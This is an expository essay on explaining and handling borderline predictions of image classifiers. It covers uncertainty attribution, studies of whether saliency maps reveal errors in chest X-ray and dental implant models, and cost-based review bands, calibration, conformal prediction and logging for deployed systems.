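A Bayesian neural network represents a range of plausible weights instead of one fixed set. To measure its total uncertainty, one can run the network with several sets of weights, average the predicted probabilities, and compute the entropy of the average, as Kose and colleagues did for deepfake detectors. Attribution methods can then explain this entropy instead of a class score.

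An ordinary gradient is a poor tool for this near the decision boundary. With two classes and a single network, let $m$ be the difference between the two class scores and $p$ the probability of the first class. The slope of the entropy $H$ is

$$\frac{dH}{dm} = -m\,p(1-p)$$

At an exact tie, $m$ is zero and entropy is at its peak, so the slope is zero and a plain gradient map of the uncertainty is blank. Close to the tie, this map is a faint copy of the contrastive map, with the signs reversed if the first class is ahead.

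CLUE (Antorán et al., 2021) belongs to a group of methods that avoid this by altering the image. They look for a small change that would make the model certain, such as a shorter muzzle for the borderline animal. The altered image shows one way to resolve the doubt, but not how much each pixel contributed to it. *Attribution of Predictive Uncertainties in Classification Models* (2021) objects that users must guess these contributions or compare the two pictures, and reports that attributions obtained this way do poorly on common tests of saliency maps. Those tests may be a harsh standard for methods that mainly produce an altered image.

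The alternative that paper proposes resembles Integrated Gradients. It starts from a reference point with no predictive uncertainty and adds up the changes in uncertainty along a path to the actual image. A generative model translates the path into pixels. The method satisfies completeness, so the attributions add up to the prediction's total uncertainty. For the borderline animal, with probabilities of 55 and 45 per cent, this total is 0.69.

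The map depends on the reference, as with any baseline. If the path starts from a very clear cat with the same ears, the change along the path is in the muzzle, which gets most of the uncertainty. If the path starts from a very clear dog with the same muzzle, the ears get most of it. Both maps add up to 0.69, but one shows what makes the animal harder to classify than the clear cat, and the other shows what makes it harder to classify than the clear dog.

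Later work used gradients again. According to Jeong and colleagues, the method in *Gradient-based Uncertainty Attribution for Explainable Bayesian Deep Learning* (2023) divides the uncertainty of a Bayesian network's prediction among the input features and identifies the regions that contribute to it. Unlike the Uncertainty Activation Map, it does not distinguish missing from conflicting evidence.

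Bayesian networks can also measure how uncertain an attribution map is, which is easy to confuse with showing where the model's doubt comes from. In *A Unified Framework for Uncertainty-Aware Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, Chen, Yu and colleagues (2026) draw an attribution map for each sampled network and then map the average and the spread. For methods that use random masks, such as LIME, they show that the total variance is the sum of the variance from differences between the networks and the variance from the masks. They tested the approach on electrical signals with 15 types of disturbance, not on photographs. An ensemble's average occlusion map matched the known location of the disturbance better than a single network's map did, although the gain depended on the type of disturbance.

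The spread can be large even when the classification is not in doubt. The networks that rely on pointed ears give an obvious cat the same score as those that rely on whiskers, but their maps differ completely. The spread can also be zero everywhere when the decision is almost a tie, as when every network in an ensemble gives the borderline animal's ears +1.6 and its muzzle −1.4.

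## Does the map help to tell a wrong borderline prediction from a right one?

Developers often display an attribution map beside a prediction, hoping a reader will notice when the classifier has used the wrong part of the image. A program could also check this by measuring how much of the map's colour falls outside the object. This would work when a network mistakes a fur cushion for a cat.

Checking a prediction against its attribution map would be most useful for borderline images. A small margin indicates that a prediction may be wrong, but it can't help distinguish a wrong prediction from a right one that is equally close to the boundary. The map could help if the evidence for wrong predictions were more often in the wrong part of the image.

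### Why a faithful map can miss an error

Many wrong predictions rely on relevant parts of the image. Suppose the borderline animal in the cat and dog table is a dog with pointed ears. The network labels it "cat", and a faithful map of "cat rather than dog" gives the ears +1.6 and the muzzle −1.4. If the same picture showed a cat with a long muzzle, the map would be identical and the label would be correct. A map depends only on the image and the network, so it can't add information about the true label that both lack. For example, the correct label for a handwritten digit halfway between a 4 and a 9 depends on which one the writer meant, and the map can't show that.

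The map is more likely to help when the doubt comes from the model. A network that has seen few zebras might rely on the grass behind the animal, and a person would see the map's colour on the grass. But colour can also be misplaced when the prediction is right. For example, a network may recognise a blurred fish partly from the man holding it. A map can reveal errors only if misplaced colour is clearly more common among wrong predictions than among right ones.

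*Debugging Tests for Model Explanations* (2020) gives one reason to doubt that the map helps. The study trained a network to distinguish birds from dogs after flipping the labels of 10 per cent of the training images. It then compared this network's maps of the mislabelled images with maps of the same images from a network trained on the correct labels. The two sets looked alike, with a structural similarity between 0.73 and 0.99 for every method tested.

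### A test on chest X-rays from three sites

Chapagai and colleagues tested directly whether maps reveal individual errors. They trained a convolutional network (DenseNet-121) and a vision transformer (ViT-B/16) on X-rays from the NIH Clinical Center in the United States. They ran both on 21,834 other X-rays from the same hospital, 720 from Stanford Hospital and 3,000 from two hospitals in Hanoi. The networks checked each X-ray for up to twelve findings, such as a collapsed lung or an enlarged heart. Each network made 303,768 decisions, one for each pair of X-ray and finding.

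The researchers tuned the decision thresholds on NIH data. Depending on the network and the site, 47 to 66 per cent of the findings that the networks flagged were wrong, so there were plenty of errors to detect.

Chapagai and colleagues reduced each map to one number, the anatomical enrichment:

$$E = \frac{\text{share of the attribution inside the chest region}}{\text{share of the image that the chest region covers}}$$

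If the chest region covers half the image and contains 80 per cent of the attribution, $E$ is 1.6. If the attribution is spread evenly over the image, $E$ is 1. A program outlines the region around the lungs and heart, so the check needs no labels from a doctor. Dividing by the size of the region makes the values comparable between hospitals that frame the chest differently.

The researchers scored each warning signal by its failure-detection AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen correct decision gets a higher value than a randomly chosen wrong one. A useless signal scores 0.5 and a perfect one scores 1. The table shows the results for flagged findings. The "combined" signal is a formula based on the size of the margin and the agreement between the network's outputs for an X-ray and its mirror image. The researchers fitted the formula to half of the NIH test patients and tested it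 on the other half and at the other sites.

| Network and site | Margin | Enrichment | Combined | Change when enrichment is added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet, NIH | 0.646 | 0.484 | 0.646 | +0.0022 |
| DenseNet, Stanford | 0.607 | 0.487 | 0.625 | −0.0087 |
| DenseNet, Hanoi | 0.685 | 0.618 | 0.669 | −0.0233 |
| ViT, NIH | 0.660 | 0.524 | 0.661 | +0.0002 |
| ViT, Stanford | 0.656 | 0.536 | 0.664 | +0.0048 |
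| ViT, Hanoi | 0.681 | 0.522 | 0.676 | +0.0017 |

Enrichment was nearly useless at the training hospital, while the margin was moderately informative everywhere. Adding enrichment to the combined signal never improved it by more than 0.0048, and the confidence intervals exclude a gain above 0.011.

In Hanoi, margin was better than enrichment for choosing which of DenseNet's flags to trust. Of all its flags there, 56.6 per cent were wrong. Keeping only the half with the largest margins lowered this to 42.1 per cent, while keeping the half with the highest enrichment lowered it to 50.3 per cent. At NIH, selecting by enrichment raised the share of wrong flags slightly, from 63.6 to 64.8 per cent.

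Enrichment failed because DenseNet's maps of wrong flags usually fell on the chest too. Fewer than 3 per cent of its flags at any site had an enrichment below 1. Even if all of those had been wrong, rejecting them would have caught less than 7 per cent of the wrong flags. Chapagai and colleagues explain that a confident false alarm comes from strong evidence for the finding, and that this evidence lies in the chest, as it does for a real finding.

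The transformer's Grad-CAM maps were nearly uniform in many cases, so its result could be due to an unsuitable method. The researchers therefore repeated the test with LIME and SHAP on a subset of the X-rays, but enrichment still scored only between 0.470 and 0.544 for the transformer.

### Why the check backfired in Hanoi

For DenseNet, the relationship between enrichment and correctness reversed between NIH and Hanoi. At NIH, flags with more concentrated maps were slightly more often wrong after adjusting for the margin and the mirror agreement, so the fitted formula counted high enrichment against a flag. In Hanoi, high enrichment went with correct flags, so the same formula made failure detection worse. The relationship reversed in the same way with LIME and SHAP.

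Much of the reversal probably comes from the mix of findings. Within single findings, enrichment was almost uninformative, with a median AUROC of 0.51 at NIH and 0.53 in Hanoi. But the overall AUROC can still rise if findings with many wrong flags also tend to have low enrichment. One example is infiltration, a hazy area in the lung. In Hanoi, DenseNet flagged it on 195 X-rays, but only 58 of the 3,000 X-rays had it, so at least 70 per cent of these flags were wrong. Their maps were also less concentrated, with a median enrichment of 1.33 compared with 1.59 for all flags. These flags therefore help to link low enrichment with errors overall, even if enrichment does not show which infiltration flags are wrong.

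Refitting the formula with labelled X-rays from Hanoi corrected the direction but did not clearly improve detection. The gain was 0.0091, with a confidence interval from −0.0080 to 0.0240.

The maps also changed between sites. DenseNet's maps became less concentrated for five of six findings at Stanford and four of ten in Hanoi, while the transformer's changed in both directions. Tracking enrichment over many patients might therefore show that the images had changed, but not whether the decisions had become less reliable.

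### Missed findings just below the threshold

When DenseNet did not flag a finding, treating high enrichment as a sign that it was right gave AUROCs of 0.351 at NIH, 0.300 at Stanford and 0.221 in Hanoi. These values are well below 0.5 because missed findings tended to have more concentrated maps than correct negatives. Treating high enrichment as a sign of a miss would instead give 0.649, 0.700 and 0.779.

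Chapagai and colleagues interpret these cases as near misses. If a patient has a small collapsed lung, the X-ray may contain strong evidence in the chest that falls just short of the threshold. An X-ray without a collapsed lung has little evidence of one, and that evidence may be scattered over the image.

A near miss also has a small margin, so the margin already contains most of this information. For DenseNet's unflagged findings, the margin alone had AUROCs of 0.830, 0.697 and 0.842. Adding enrichment to the formula fitted at NIH raised the AUROC by at most 0.0018 for DenseNet and 0.0076 for the transformer.

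The maps did contain some extra information about misses at hospitals other than the training hospital. After the researchers refitted the formula to local labels, enrichment added 0.030 for DenseNet and 0.052 for the transformer at Stanford, and 0.024 for DenseNet in Hanoi. They added these exploratory analyses after their planned tests. They think labelled local cases are better used to adjust the thresholds and confidence scores.

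### Thresholds that did not transfer

The study's worst failures came from the thresholds. At Stanford, DenseNet's sensitivity (the share of real cases it flagged) for edema, or fluid in the lungs, fell from 0.424 to 0.008. It flagged one case out of 121, and the transformer flagged none of them. DenseNet's sensitivity for an enlarged heart fell from 0.409 to 0.136. Some sensitivities rose, such as the transformer's for atelectasis (a partly collapsed lung), from 0.495 to 0.700.

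DenseNet still ranked the X-rays fairly well. For both edema and an enlarged heart, an X-ray with the finding scored higher than one without it in more than 82 per cent of pairs. A model can rank X-rays well even if its threshold is useless. Suppose every edema logit is 2 lower at a new hospital than at the old one. The order of the patients stays the same, but a patient whose logit would have been 1 above the threshold is now 1 below it.

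Such a shift also changes which images are borderline. If the old threshold separated sick from healthy patients as well as possible, the best threshold at the new hospital is 2 lower. An X-ray at the new threshold is the hardest to decide, but its margin from the old one is −2, so the system treats it as a fairly clear negative. The map can't be used to detect this mistake because it doesn't depend on the threshold.

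### How far the X-ray result reaches

Enrichment is a crude summary of a map because the chest region includes both lungs and the heart, so colour on the healthy lung counts as much as colour on the diseased one. A radiologist looking for a specific abnormality could make a finer judgment, but Chapagai and colleagues did not test how radiologists use the maps.

However, a finer check that rejected every flag with a misplaced peak would discard many real findings. On 520 findings that radiologists had outlined at Stanford, the peak of the Grad-CAM map fell inside the outline for 57.5 per cent with DenseNet and 38.1 per cent with the transformer. Other radiologists, asked to mark the most representative point, placed it inside the outline for 88.8 per cent.

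The study also did not test whether disagreement between attribution methods could signal an error. The methods often disagreed, and DenseNet's enrichment values from LIME correlated only weakly with those from Grad-CAM and SHAP.

The main limitation for borderline images is that the results combine close and clear decisions. Enrichment could be more informative among flags just above the threshold, where the margins are too similar to separate right from wrong, but an average over all flags might hide this. Among flagged findings, enrichment was almost unrelated to the size of the margin, so its failure was not merely due to overlap with the margin.

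At the training hospital, some flags counted as wrong may be real findings missing from the labels, because software extracted the NIH labels from written reports. The labels at the other sites came from the consensus of several radiologists.

### Using the map to choose what to change

*Attribution-Based Confidence Metric For Deep Neural Networks* (Jha, Raj and colleagues, 2019) describes a method that changes the pixels the attributions mark as influential and checks whether the label stays the same, rather than judging whether the map highlights a plausible part of the image.

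The method first calculates an attribution $A_j$ for each pixel value $x_j$, with a black image as the baseline. It then makes many altered copies of the image by resetting pixels to black, and chooses pixel $j$ with probability

$$P_j = \frac{|A_j/x_j|}{\sum_k |A_k/x_k|}$$

The ratio of a pixel's attribution to its value, $A_j/x_j$, approximates how strongly the output responds to pixel $j$. The confidence is the share of altered copies that keep the original label. Changing pixels at random would mostly alter ones that hardly affect the output, so finding a change of label would take far more copies.

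Jha and colleagues give the example of a photograph of a yawl, a type of sailing boat. The network still classified it as a yawl after they masked the pixels with the highest attributions. When they added a patch designed to make the network classify the image as a banana, masking the highest-attribution pixels often changed the label back to "yawl".

In tests of the method, a network trained on handwritten digits had a confidence above 0.85 for 70 per cent of ordinary digits, but for only 19 per cent of clothing pictures and 26 per cent of pictures from the notMNIST set. Confidence was also low for most ImageNet photographs with an adversarial patch. These inputs came from outside the training data or were deliberately manipulated, so the tests do not show how well the method detects ordinary errors near the decision boundary.

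The cat and dog table suggests a difficulty there. Assume that each altered copy hides one region and that all regions have the same $x_j$. For the borderline animal, the cat map's values of 2.0, 0.5 and 1.5 mean that half of the copies hide the ears, an eighth hide the muzzle and the rest hide the coat. Only hiding the ears changes the label to "dog", so the confidence is 0.5. For the clear cat, hiding any one region leaves the label unchanged, so the confidence is 1. The method correctly identifies the close decision, but it returns 0.5 whether the borderline animal is really a cat or a dog.

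*Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) describes attribution-based confidence as a way to detect when a system is unsure without access to the network's internals. It adds that developers would have to justify assuming that the attributions are accurate, and would probably need a separate monitor for the system's surroundings.

These results do not contradict those of Chapagai and colleagues, because enrichment uses only the map, while attribution-based confidence runs the classifier again on altered images. Those outputs can show how easily the label changes, which the position of the colour does not show.

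### What people conclude from a map

People may notice things that a single number does not capture. *HIVE* (Kim, Meister and colleagues, 2021) tested this with 950 participants recruited online, in 19 studies of 50 people each. The pictures came from ImageNet and the CUB-200 bird collection. Participants did not see the class names, so they could not simply check the label against the picture.

In one task, participants saw a prediction with its map and judged whether the prediction was correct. With Grad-CAM on the birds, they accepted 72.4 per cent of the correct predictions and 67.2 per cent of the incorrect ones. On ImageNet, the figures were 70.8 and 55.2 per cent. The maps therefore helped people somewhat to tell correct predictions from incorrect ones, but people still accepted most of the incorrect ones.

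In a harder task, participants saw four maps of the same photograph, each for a different class, and tried to pick the one for the correct class. Some also chose the class they thought the network had predicted. Guessing would be right 25 per cent of the time. The table shows the results for Grad-CAM.

| Pictures | Network's prediction | Found the correct class | Found the network's prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
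| Birds | Correct | 71.2% | 69.2% |
| Birds | Incorrect | 26.4% | 53.6% |
| ImageNet | Correct | 51.2% | 48.0% |
| ImageNet | Incorrect | 30.0% | 35.6% |

The second row shows that when the network misidentified a bird, people could identify the network's choice from the maps about half the time, but they did little better than chance at finding the right species. One would expect this if the maps reflect the network's scores and contain little additional information about the correct answer.

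Participants struggled even to identify the class that BagNet had chosen. BagNet predicts the class whose map has the largest sum, so they only had to pick the map with the most red and least blue. They succeeded for 50.4 per cent of correct bird predictions and 30.0 per cent of incorrect ones. Kim and colleagues suggest that the maps of the leading classes look alike to people. Nearly tied classes should be especially hard to tell apart by their maps.

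The participants were not bird experts, and an ornithologist who also saw the species name might do better. Kim and colleagues separated correct from incorrect predictions but not close decisions from clear ones. Participants still valued explanations, and on average they would prefer a model without them only if it were 6.2 to 10.9 percentage points more accurate.

Attribution maps may help more with data other than images. *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods* (2021) cites earlier studies in which attributions improved people's decisions about film reviews and medical tables, but helped little in predicting house prices. A highlighted patch of a photograph often has no meaning on its own, unlike a highlighted word.

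### Do experts notice when the model is wrong?

Jabbour and colleagues tested whether explanations help hospital clinicians tell wrong predictions from right ones in a randomised study published in 2023. According to McKnight's Senior Living, 457 clinicians judged the causes of acute respiratory failure in patient cases. They assessed two cases without AI, three with predictions from a standard model and three with predictions from a systematically biased one. The Hospitalist reports that 226 of the clinicians also saw explanations and 231 did not.

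The standard model raised accuracy over the baseline by 2.9 percentage points without explanations and by 4.4 points with them, according to Healthcare Dive. The biased model lowered accuracy by 11.3 points. Explanations recovered 2.3 points of that loss, but this improvement was not statistically significant.

The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* reports that explanations did not reliably protect clinicians from being misled by biased AI, even though the clinicians had relevant training and the explanations openly highlighted irrelevant features, such as low bone density in patients over 80. The clinicians may not have known that such a pattern was a sign of a faulty model. *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations* also found that participants in its user study relied overwhelmingly on the predicted labels instead of the maps.

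Other studies of medical readers find small or uncertain effects. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a 2026 systematic review, describes an experiment in which 35 neurosurgeons assessed 25 brain scans. They were 82.5 per cent accurate on their own, 87.7 per cent with an AI prediction and 88.5 per cent with a SmoothGrad map as well. The last increase was not statistically significant. The review rated only eight studies, or 15.7 per cent, as having a low risk of bias.

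The most encouraging result comes from *Evaluation of a Deep Learning and XAI based Facial Phenotyping Tool* (2025), in which clinical users identified genetic syndromes from photographs of faces. With explanations, users' confidence on average rose more after a correct prediction (by 0.409, versus 0.296 without explanations) and fell more after an incorrect one (by 0.154, versus 0.056). Both differences are in the desired direction, but according to the study, the standard errors are large and confirming the effect would take more participants.

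The same study suggests that incorrect predictions may have misled users partly because of the probability shown with them. A clinician who would question a wrong diagnosis at 52 per cent could accept the same diagnosis at 95 per cent. An average over all wrong predictions could therefore hide a map's effect on borderline cases, whether the map helps readers to reconsider a guess or encourages them to accept it.

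## How should a deployed system detect and handle borderline images?

A deployed system has to detect borderline images without knowing their correct labels. Its developers can set up detection and handling in seven steps: calibrate the outputs on local images, set the decision threshold, define a review band around it, add a second warning signal, look for the likely cause of the doubt, choose an action to match, and log the outcome. Experiments support some of these steps, while others rest on arithmetic or are only plausible.

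### Calibrating on local images

To check calibration, developers collect labelled images from the place where the system will be used. They group the images by output and compare each group's average output with the share of its images that have the finding. If 60 of 200 X-rays with outputs near 0.3 show a collapsed lung, the outputs in that range are calibrated.

Raw outputs can fail this check because of how the network learned. Chapagai and colleagues gave positive examples extra weight when they trained their chest X-ray networks, because most findings are rare. For 12 of the 14 findings, a positive X-ray counted 8 times as much as a negative one. If the true probability of a finding is $p$, a network that fits such weighted data perfectly outputs

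$$\frac{8p}{8p + (1-p)}$$

An X-ray with a 5 per cent chance of showing the finding then gets an output of 0.30. This did not distort the study's decisions, because the researchers tuned a threshold for each finding. But anyone who read the outputs as probabilities would overestimate the risk.

Temperature scaling is a simple correction that divides all the class scores by one constant before softmax. Developers choose the constant that makes the probabilities best fit the local labels. Dividing by this constant never changes which class has the highest score. It also can't correct a uniform shift, such as edema logits that are all 2 too low at a new hospital, because it moves positive and negative logits in opposite directions. A detector for a single finding therefore also needs an added constant. For example, adding 2 to a logit of −3 raises the probability from 0.05 to 0.27.

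Local calibration requires many images if the finding is rare. If 200 X-rays each have a true probability of 0.05 of being positive, the number of positives can range by chance from about 4 to 16, or 2 to 8 per cent. Only 16 of the 720 Stanford X-rays in the same study showed a collapsed lung.

### Deriving the review band from costs

Suppose that a missed collapsed lung costs 20, a false alarm costs 2 and a review by a radiologist costs 1, in any unit. If the calibrated probability is $p$, reporting "no finding" costs $20p$ on average and reporting a finding costs $2(1-p)$. Without the option of a review, the threshold is where these two costs are equal:

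$$20p = 2(1-p) \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = \tfrac{1}{11} \approx 0.09$$

Assuming that the radiologist is always right, a review has a loss of 1 whatever the probability $p$ of a finding. This is less than the expected loss from reporting "no finding" if $20p > 1$, and less than the expected loss from reporting a finding if $2(1-p) > 1$. The system should therefore send an X-ray to review if $p$ is between 0.05 and 0.5.

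| Calibrated probability | Cost of "no finding" | Cost of "finding" | Cost of review | Cheapest choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0.40 | 1.96 | 1 | No finding |
| 0.05 | 1.00 | 1.90 | 1 | No finding or review |
| 0.09 (1/11) | 1.82 | 1.82 | 1 | Review |
| 0.30 | 6.00 | 1.40 | 1 | Review |
| 0.50 | 10.00 | 1.00 | 1 | Finding or review |
| 0.80 | 16.00 | 0.40 | 1 | Finding |

The band extends further above the threshold than below it, both in probability (0.41 versus 0.04) and in logits (2.30 versus 0.64). A rule that sent every X-ray within one logit of the threshold to review would cover probabilities from 0.04 to 0.21, so it would automatically flag an X-ray at 0.4, even though a review would have a lower expected cost.

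This is a version of Chow's rule, which Chow published in 1970. In the simplest case, both kinds of error cost 1 and a rejection costs $c$, so the classifier should reject whenever the probability is between $c$ and $1-c$. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) gives an example where $c$ is 0.2, so the band runs from 0.2 to 0.8. The paper points out that the rule depends only on which side of each limit a probability falls, so confusing 0.88 with 0.96 doesn't change the decision. In the X-ray example, calibration has to be accurate around 0.05 and 0.5 and matters less elsewhere.

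Radiologists also make mistakes, which narrows the band. If they miss 10 per cent of collapsed lungs and raise false alarms on 5 per cent of healthy patients, a review costs $1 + 2p + 0.1(1-p)$ on average. The band then runs from 0.06 to 0.23. A shortage of radiologists also narrows the band. If a hospital reviewed only X-rays for which a perfect review saved at least 0.5, the band would run from 0.075 to 0.25. A perfect review that cost more than 1.82 would never be worthwhile.

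Developers may not trust the probabilities enough to use these formulas. *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023) notes that they are especially hard to estimate with deep networks, and *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018) considers it impossible to know them exactly in practice. Developers can instead try many pairs of cut-offs on labelled local images and keep the pair with the lowest total cost. The 2018 paper cites studies in which this approach beat Chow's rule on real data, although the two are equivalent in theory. Its own method instead limits the share of cases the classifier may reject, which helps if nobody can agree on the costs.

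Developers should not copy a threshold from a study with different aims. Chapagai and colleagues, for example, chose theirs to maximise the F1 score, which penalises a missed finding and a false alarm equally. Their method for finding a steadier threshold is still useful. They drew 25 random resamples of the validation data, found the best threshold for each, and took the median.

### A confidence cut-off that failed

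Esen and Üstün (2026), in *Deep Learning-Based Identification of Dental Implant Systems from Two-Dimensional Radiographs*, tested a simpler rule, which accepts a prediction if the highest class probability exceeds a cut-off. Their network identifies twelve brands of dental implant on X-rays. Dentists need to know the brand to find matching parts when a screw loosens or an implant breaks, but the patient's records may be lost. The network correctly identified 96.2 per cent of 531 test implants and misidentified 20.

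Raising the cut-off from 0.5 to 0.6 reduced the share of accepted predictions from 98.3 to 63.5 per cent. The share fell to 42.0 per cent at 0.8 and 12.1 per cent at 0.9. Accuracy among the accepted predictions stayed between 96.2 and 97.0 per cent throughout.

These figures imply that at a cut-off of 0.9, 64 implants would have skipped review, 2 of them wrongly classified. A dentist would have had to check the other 467 to find 18 errors. The error rate was 3.9 per cent among those 467 and 3.1 per cent among the 64, so choosing implants for review at random would have worked almost as well.

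Label smoothing is part of the explanation. This training technique sets the target probability for the labelled class slightly below 1 and spreads the remainder over all the classes. With twelve classes and a smoothing of 0.05, for example, the target is about 0.954 for the labelled brand and 0.004 for each of the others, so training doesn't push the network's confidence above 0.954. Esen and Üstün report a ceiling of about 0.95, which is only about 0.05 above a cut-off of 0.9. They also trained the network on blends of two images with labels mixed to match, which may have lowered its confidence further.

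The ceiling explains why a high cut-off rejects so many correct predictions, but not why the median confidence was almost as high for wrong predictions (0.73) as for correct ones (0.78). Calibration, which Esen and Üstün leave to future work, would mainly solve the problem of rejected correct predictions. The network is underconfident, because it is right 96 per cent of the time but its typical confidence is 0.78. Temperature scaling could raise its probabilities to match its accuracy, but it would also raise those of the wrong predictions.

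Esen and Üstün recommend accepting the highest-scoring brand without a cut-off. Their study included only 20 errors, so it provides little evidence about whether another signal would work better. One candidate is the gap in probability between the two leading brands, which the highest probability alone does not show.

They also propose sending an image for manual review when its Grad-CAM map highlights the background. This would have caught few of their own errors. In the maps of the 20 misclassified implants, the highlighting stayed on the implant, although in three cases some of it fell on a neighbouring implant.

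### Adding a second signal

The margin was the most reliable error signal in the chest X-ray study, but only a moderate one, so a system may need a second signal. It can classify the image again after a change that should not affect the label, such as a slight shift, and measure how much the output changes. Chapagai and colleagues used the difference between the probabilities for an X-ray and its mirror image. At Stanford, this difference detected DenseNet's wrong flags about as well as the margin did, with an AUROC of 0.616 against 0.607. The margin did better in the other five combinations of network and site.

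Rerunning the classifier on a slightly altered copy of the image catches decisions that depend on accidental details, such as the exact framing. It misses errors that survive the alteration. For example, a fur cushion still looks like a cat's coat when the image is mirrored. The check also partly duplicates the margin between the top two scores, because a tiny shift in those scores is enough to flip a near-tie. Developers should therefore record how much the scores changed, not just whether the label did.

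An ensemble, a group of networks trained separately on the same task, gives information about model uncertainty. Suppose three networks give one X-ray probabilities of 0.30, 0.30 and 0.30, and another 0.05, 0.05 and 0.80. Both averages are 0.30, in the middle of the review band, but the networks disagree only about the second X-ray, which suggests that the training data did not determine how to classify images like it. An ensemble misses errors that all its networks have learned from the same data. High average uncertainty does not guarantee that errors will be caught either, since the deepfake detector was confidently wrong about most FaceSwap videos.

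Conformal prediction returns a set of labels instead of one, and limits how often the set leaves out the correct label. To aim for sets that include the correct label 90 per cent of the time, developers might take 99 labelled images that the network has not trained on. For each image, they subtract the probability of the correct class from 1, then use the 90th smallest result as the cutoff. If the cutoff is 0.70, the set for a new image contains every class with a probability of at least 0.30. With probabilities of 49, 44 and 7 per cent for cat, dog and fox, the system would return "cat or dog".

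The 90 per cent guarantee is a mathematical result that holds even when the probabilities are badly calibrated, as long as the new images come from the same source as the labelled ones. Using the system at another hospital can break that condition.

The guarantee is also an average over all images, which can hide failures on some of them. Under a 90 per cent guarantee, if 80 per cent of images get one label and the rest get two that always include the right one, the single labels could be wrong 12.5 per cent of the time. The problem can be worse for rare findings. If 5 per cent of patients have a collapsed lung, a system that answers "no collapsed lung" for everyone misses every case but still includes the correct answer 95 per cent of the time. Developers can prevent this by calculating separate limits from images with and without the finding. Conformal prediction is most useful for listing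 the plausible labels when there are many classes. It doesn't account for the relative harm of missed cases and false alarms, so it can't replace the review band.

### Matching the action to the cause

How the system should handle a borderline image depends on why the margin is small. It should check every image for poor quality and unfamiliar content, not just those in the review band, because both can also cause confident errors.

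If an image is degraded, it is usually best to take another. Software can measure sharpness, exposure and resolution, and compare them with the range in which developers tested the system. *Four Principles of Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Phillips, Hahn and colleagues, 2021), a report from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), gives the example of a bird classifier that receives a blurry photograph. The classifier could return a message that it has detected a bird but that the picture is too poor to identify the species. If nobody can retake the image, a person should judge the original. Sharpening it with a generative model is risky because the added detail may come from the model's training data instead of the scene.

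A sharp image may support two labels. Typical signs are an ensemble whose members all give the two labels nearly equal probability, or a conformal set with two classes. The system should send such an image to a person, with a map for each label and a contrastive map between them. Esen and Üstün's network mistook 4 of 18 BioHorizons implants for the similar BEGO brand. If a dentist can't tell the two apart on a flat X-ray either, the dentist needs other evidence, such as the patient's records or a three-dimensional scan.

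When an image is unlike anything the system was trained to classify, the system should return no label. Phillips and colleagues give the example of a picture of an apple, for which a bird classifier should report that it found no bird. A standard classifier cannot do this by itself, because softmax divides all the probability among the classes it was trained on. Esen and Üstün's network can identify twelve implant brands, while the market has more than 2,000 implant systems. A person should identify an unfamiliar implant without seeing the network's prediction, and developers can keep the image for retraining.

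A review band can miss many errors, as results from the complete dental system show. A separate network first marks the implants on the X-ray and passes each marked region to the brand classifier. It marked 625 regions, 96 of which matched no implant in the expert's annotations. The classifier got the brand wrong for only 19 of the other 529. More than four in five wrong outputs therefore came from regions for which no brand counted as correct, which the brand classifier's confidence is not designed to detect.

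Matching actions to causes in this way follows from how the errors arise. Neither the dental study nor the chest X-ray study tested it.

### What the reviewer should see

The arithmetic and experiments in the earlier sections support four rules for displaying a borderline image.

| Rule | Mistake it prevents | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Use one colour scale for all images from the same network | Taking a faint map for strong evidence | Arithmetic |
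| Show positive and negative values in different colours | Overlooking the opposing evidence, or reading it as support | Arithmetic, and measured differences between signed and absolute maps |
| Name the rival class | Taking evidence that both classes share for the deciding evidence | Blurring experiments, repeated for birds by a second team |
| Print the margin next to the map | Taking a clear map for a certain decision | Margin tested as an error signal, but not as part of this display |

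The experiments behind the table tested networks and maps, not readers, so the benefit to readers is an assumption. For a single finding, the rival is the absence of that finding. The display should show the calibrated probability and the limits of the review band, for example "0.22, review between 0.05 and 0.50". If the map's baseline is not at the threshold, it should also show the baseline's contribution.

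Reviewers could also record their own judgment before they see the system's label and map. A wrong label would then be less likely to influence them the way the biased model influenced the hospital clinicians, and developers would have an independent answer to compare with the system's output. Each review would take longer, however, which would narrow the band of images worth reviewing.

### The case for withholding the map

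Some evidence suggests reviewers would be better off without a map. Chapagai and colleagues conclude that a map that looks right should not reassure anyone, because the wrong flags in their study usually looked as plausible as the correct ones. Phillips and colleagues warn that an inaccurate explanation can lead to a wrong decision, for instance by directing a face examiner's attention to the wrong features.

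Skipping the maps of uncertain images, which may be unstable anyway, would also save computing time. In one test by Mikriukov and colleagues, LIME needed 5,000 runs of the model for each explanation, while estimating the model's uncertainty took 50. They add that developers have to set the uncertainty cut-off for each dataset, and that a system could also display the uncertainty beside the map instead of hiding the map.

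Withholding maps for uncertain images would deprive reviewers of them when the decisions are difficult. A reviewer needs the map to see that the network has relied on a cushion, or that one small region of a photograph looks edited. A small margin does not by itself make a map unstable, so instability is not a general reason to withhold these maps.

A reasonable compromise is to decide whether to show attribution maps based on why the image is borderline. If the image supports two labels, the system should show the maps for both so that the reviewer can compare the evidence. It should omit maps for an unfamiliar image, because a map for a label that can't be right only distracts the reviewer. If the image is degraded, the system can withhold the map until someone has tried to take a better picture. This proposal has not been tested directly. A suitable trial would give reviewers borderline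 images with either the margin alone or the margin and a map, and compare their accuracy.

### Logging the outcomes

The log should record the raw output, the calibrated probability, the threshold and band in use, the network version, the second signal, the suspected cause, the action and the reviewer's decision. Staff should add the true answer when it becomes known, for example from a later scan. The reviewer's decision is a poor substitute for the true answer if the reviewer saw the system's label first.

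A log of reviewed cases omits the errors that never reached a reviewer. If a system clears 10,000 X-rays a month, and the average probability it gives them of showing a collapsed lung is 0.01, it should miss about 100 collapsed lungs. A radiologist who checks a random 500 of the cleared X-rays should find about 5. Finding 15 would suggest that the system misses three times as many as its probabilities imply and needs recalibrating. Developers should also track the share of images in the review band. A sudden increase may mean that a new scanner or a different group of patients has changed the inputs.

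### What official guidance asks for

One of NIST's four principles for systems meant to be explainable, "Knowledge Limits", is that a system should operate only under the conditions it was designed for and only when it is confident enough in its output. The report does not set a confidence level or a method of measuring confidence. Phillips and colleagues recognise that not every system needs explanations. They also distinguish the accuracy of an explanation from the accuracy of a decision, so a faithful map of a wrong prediction would still count as an accurate explanation.

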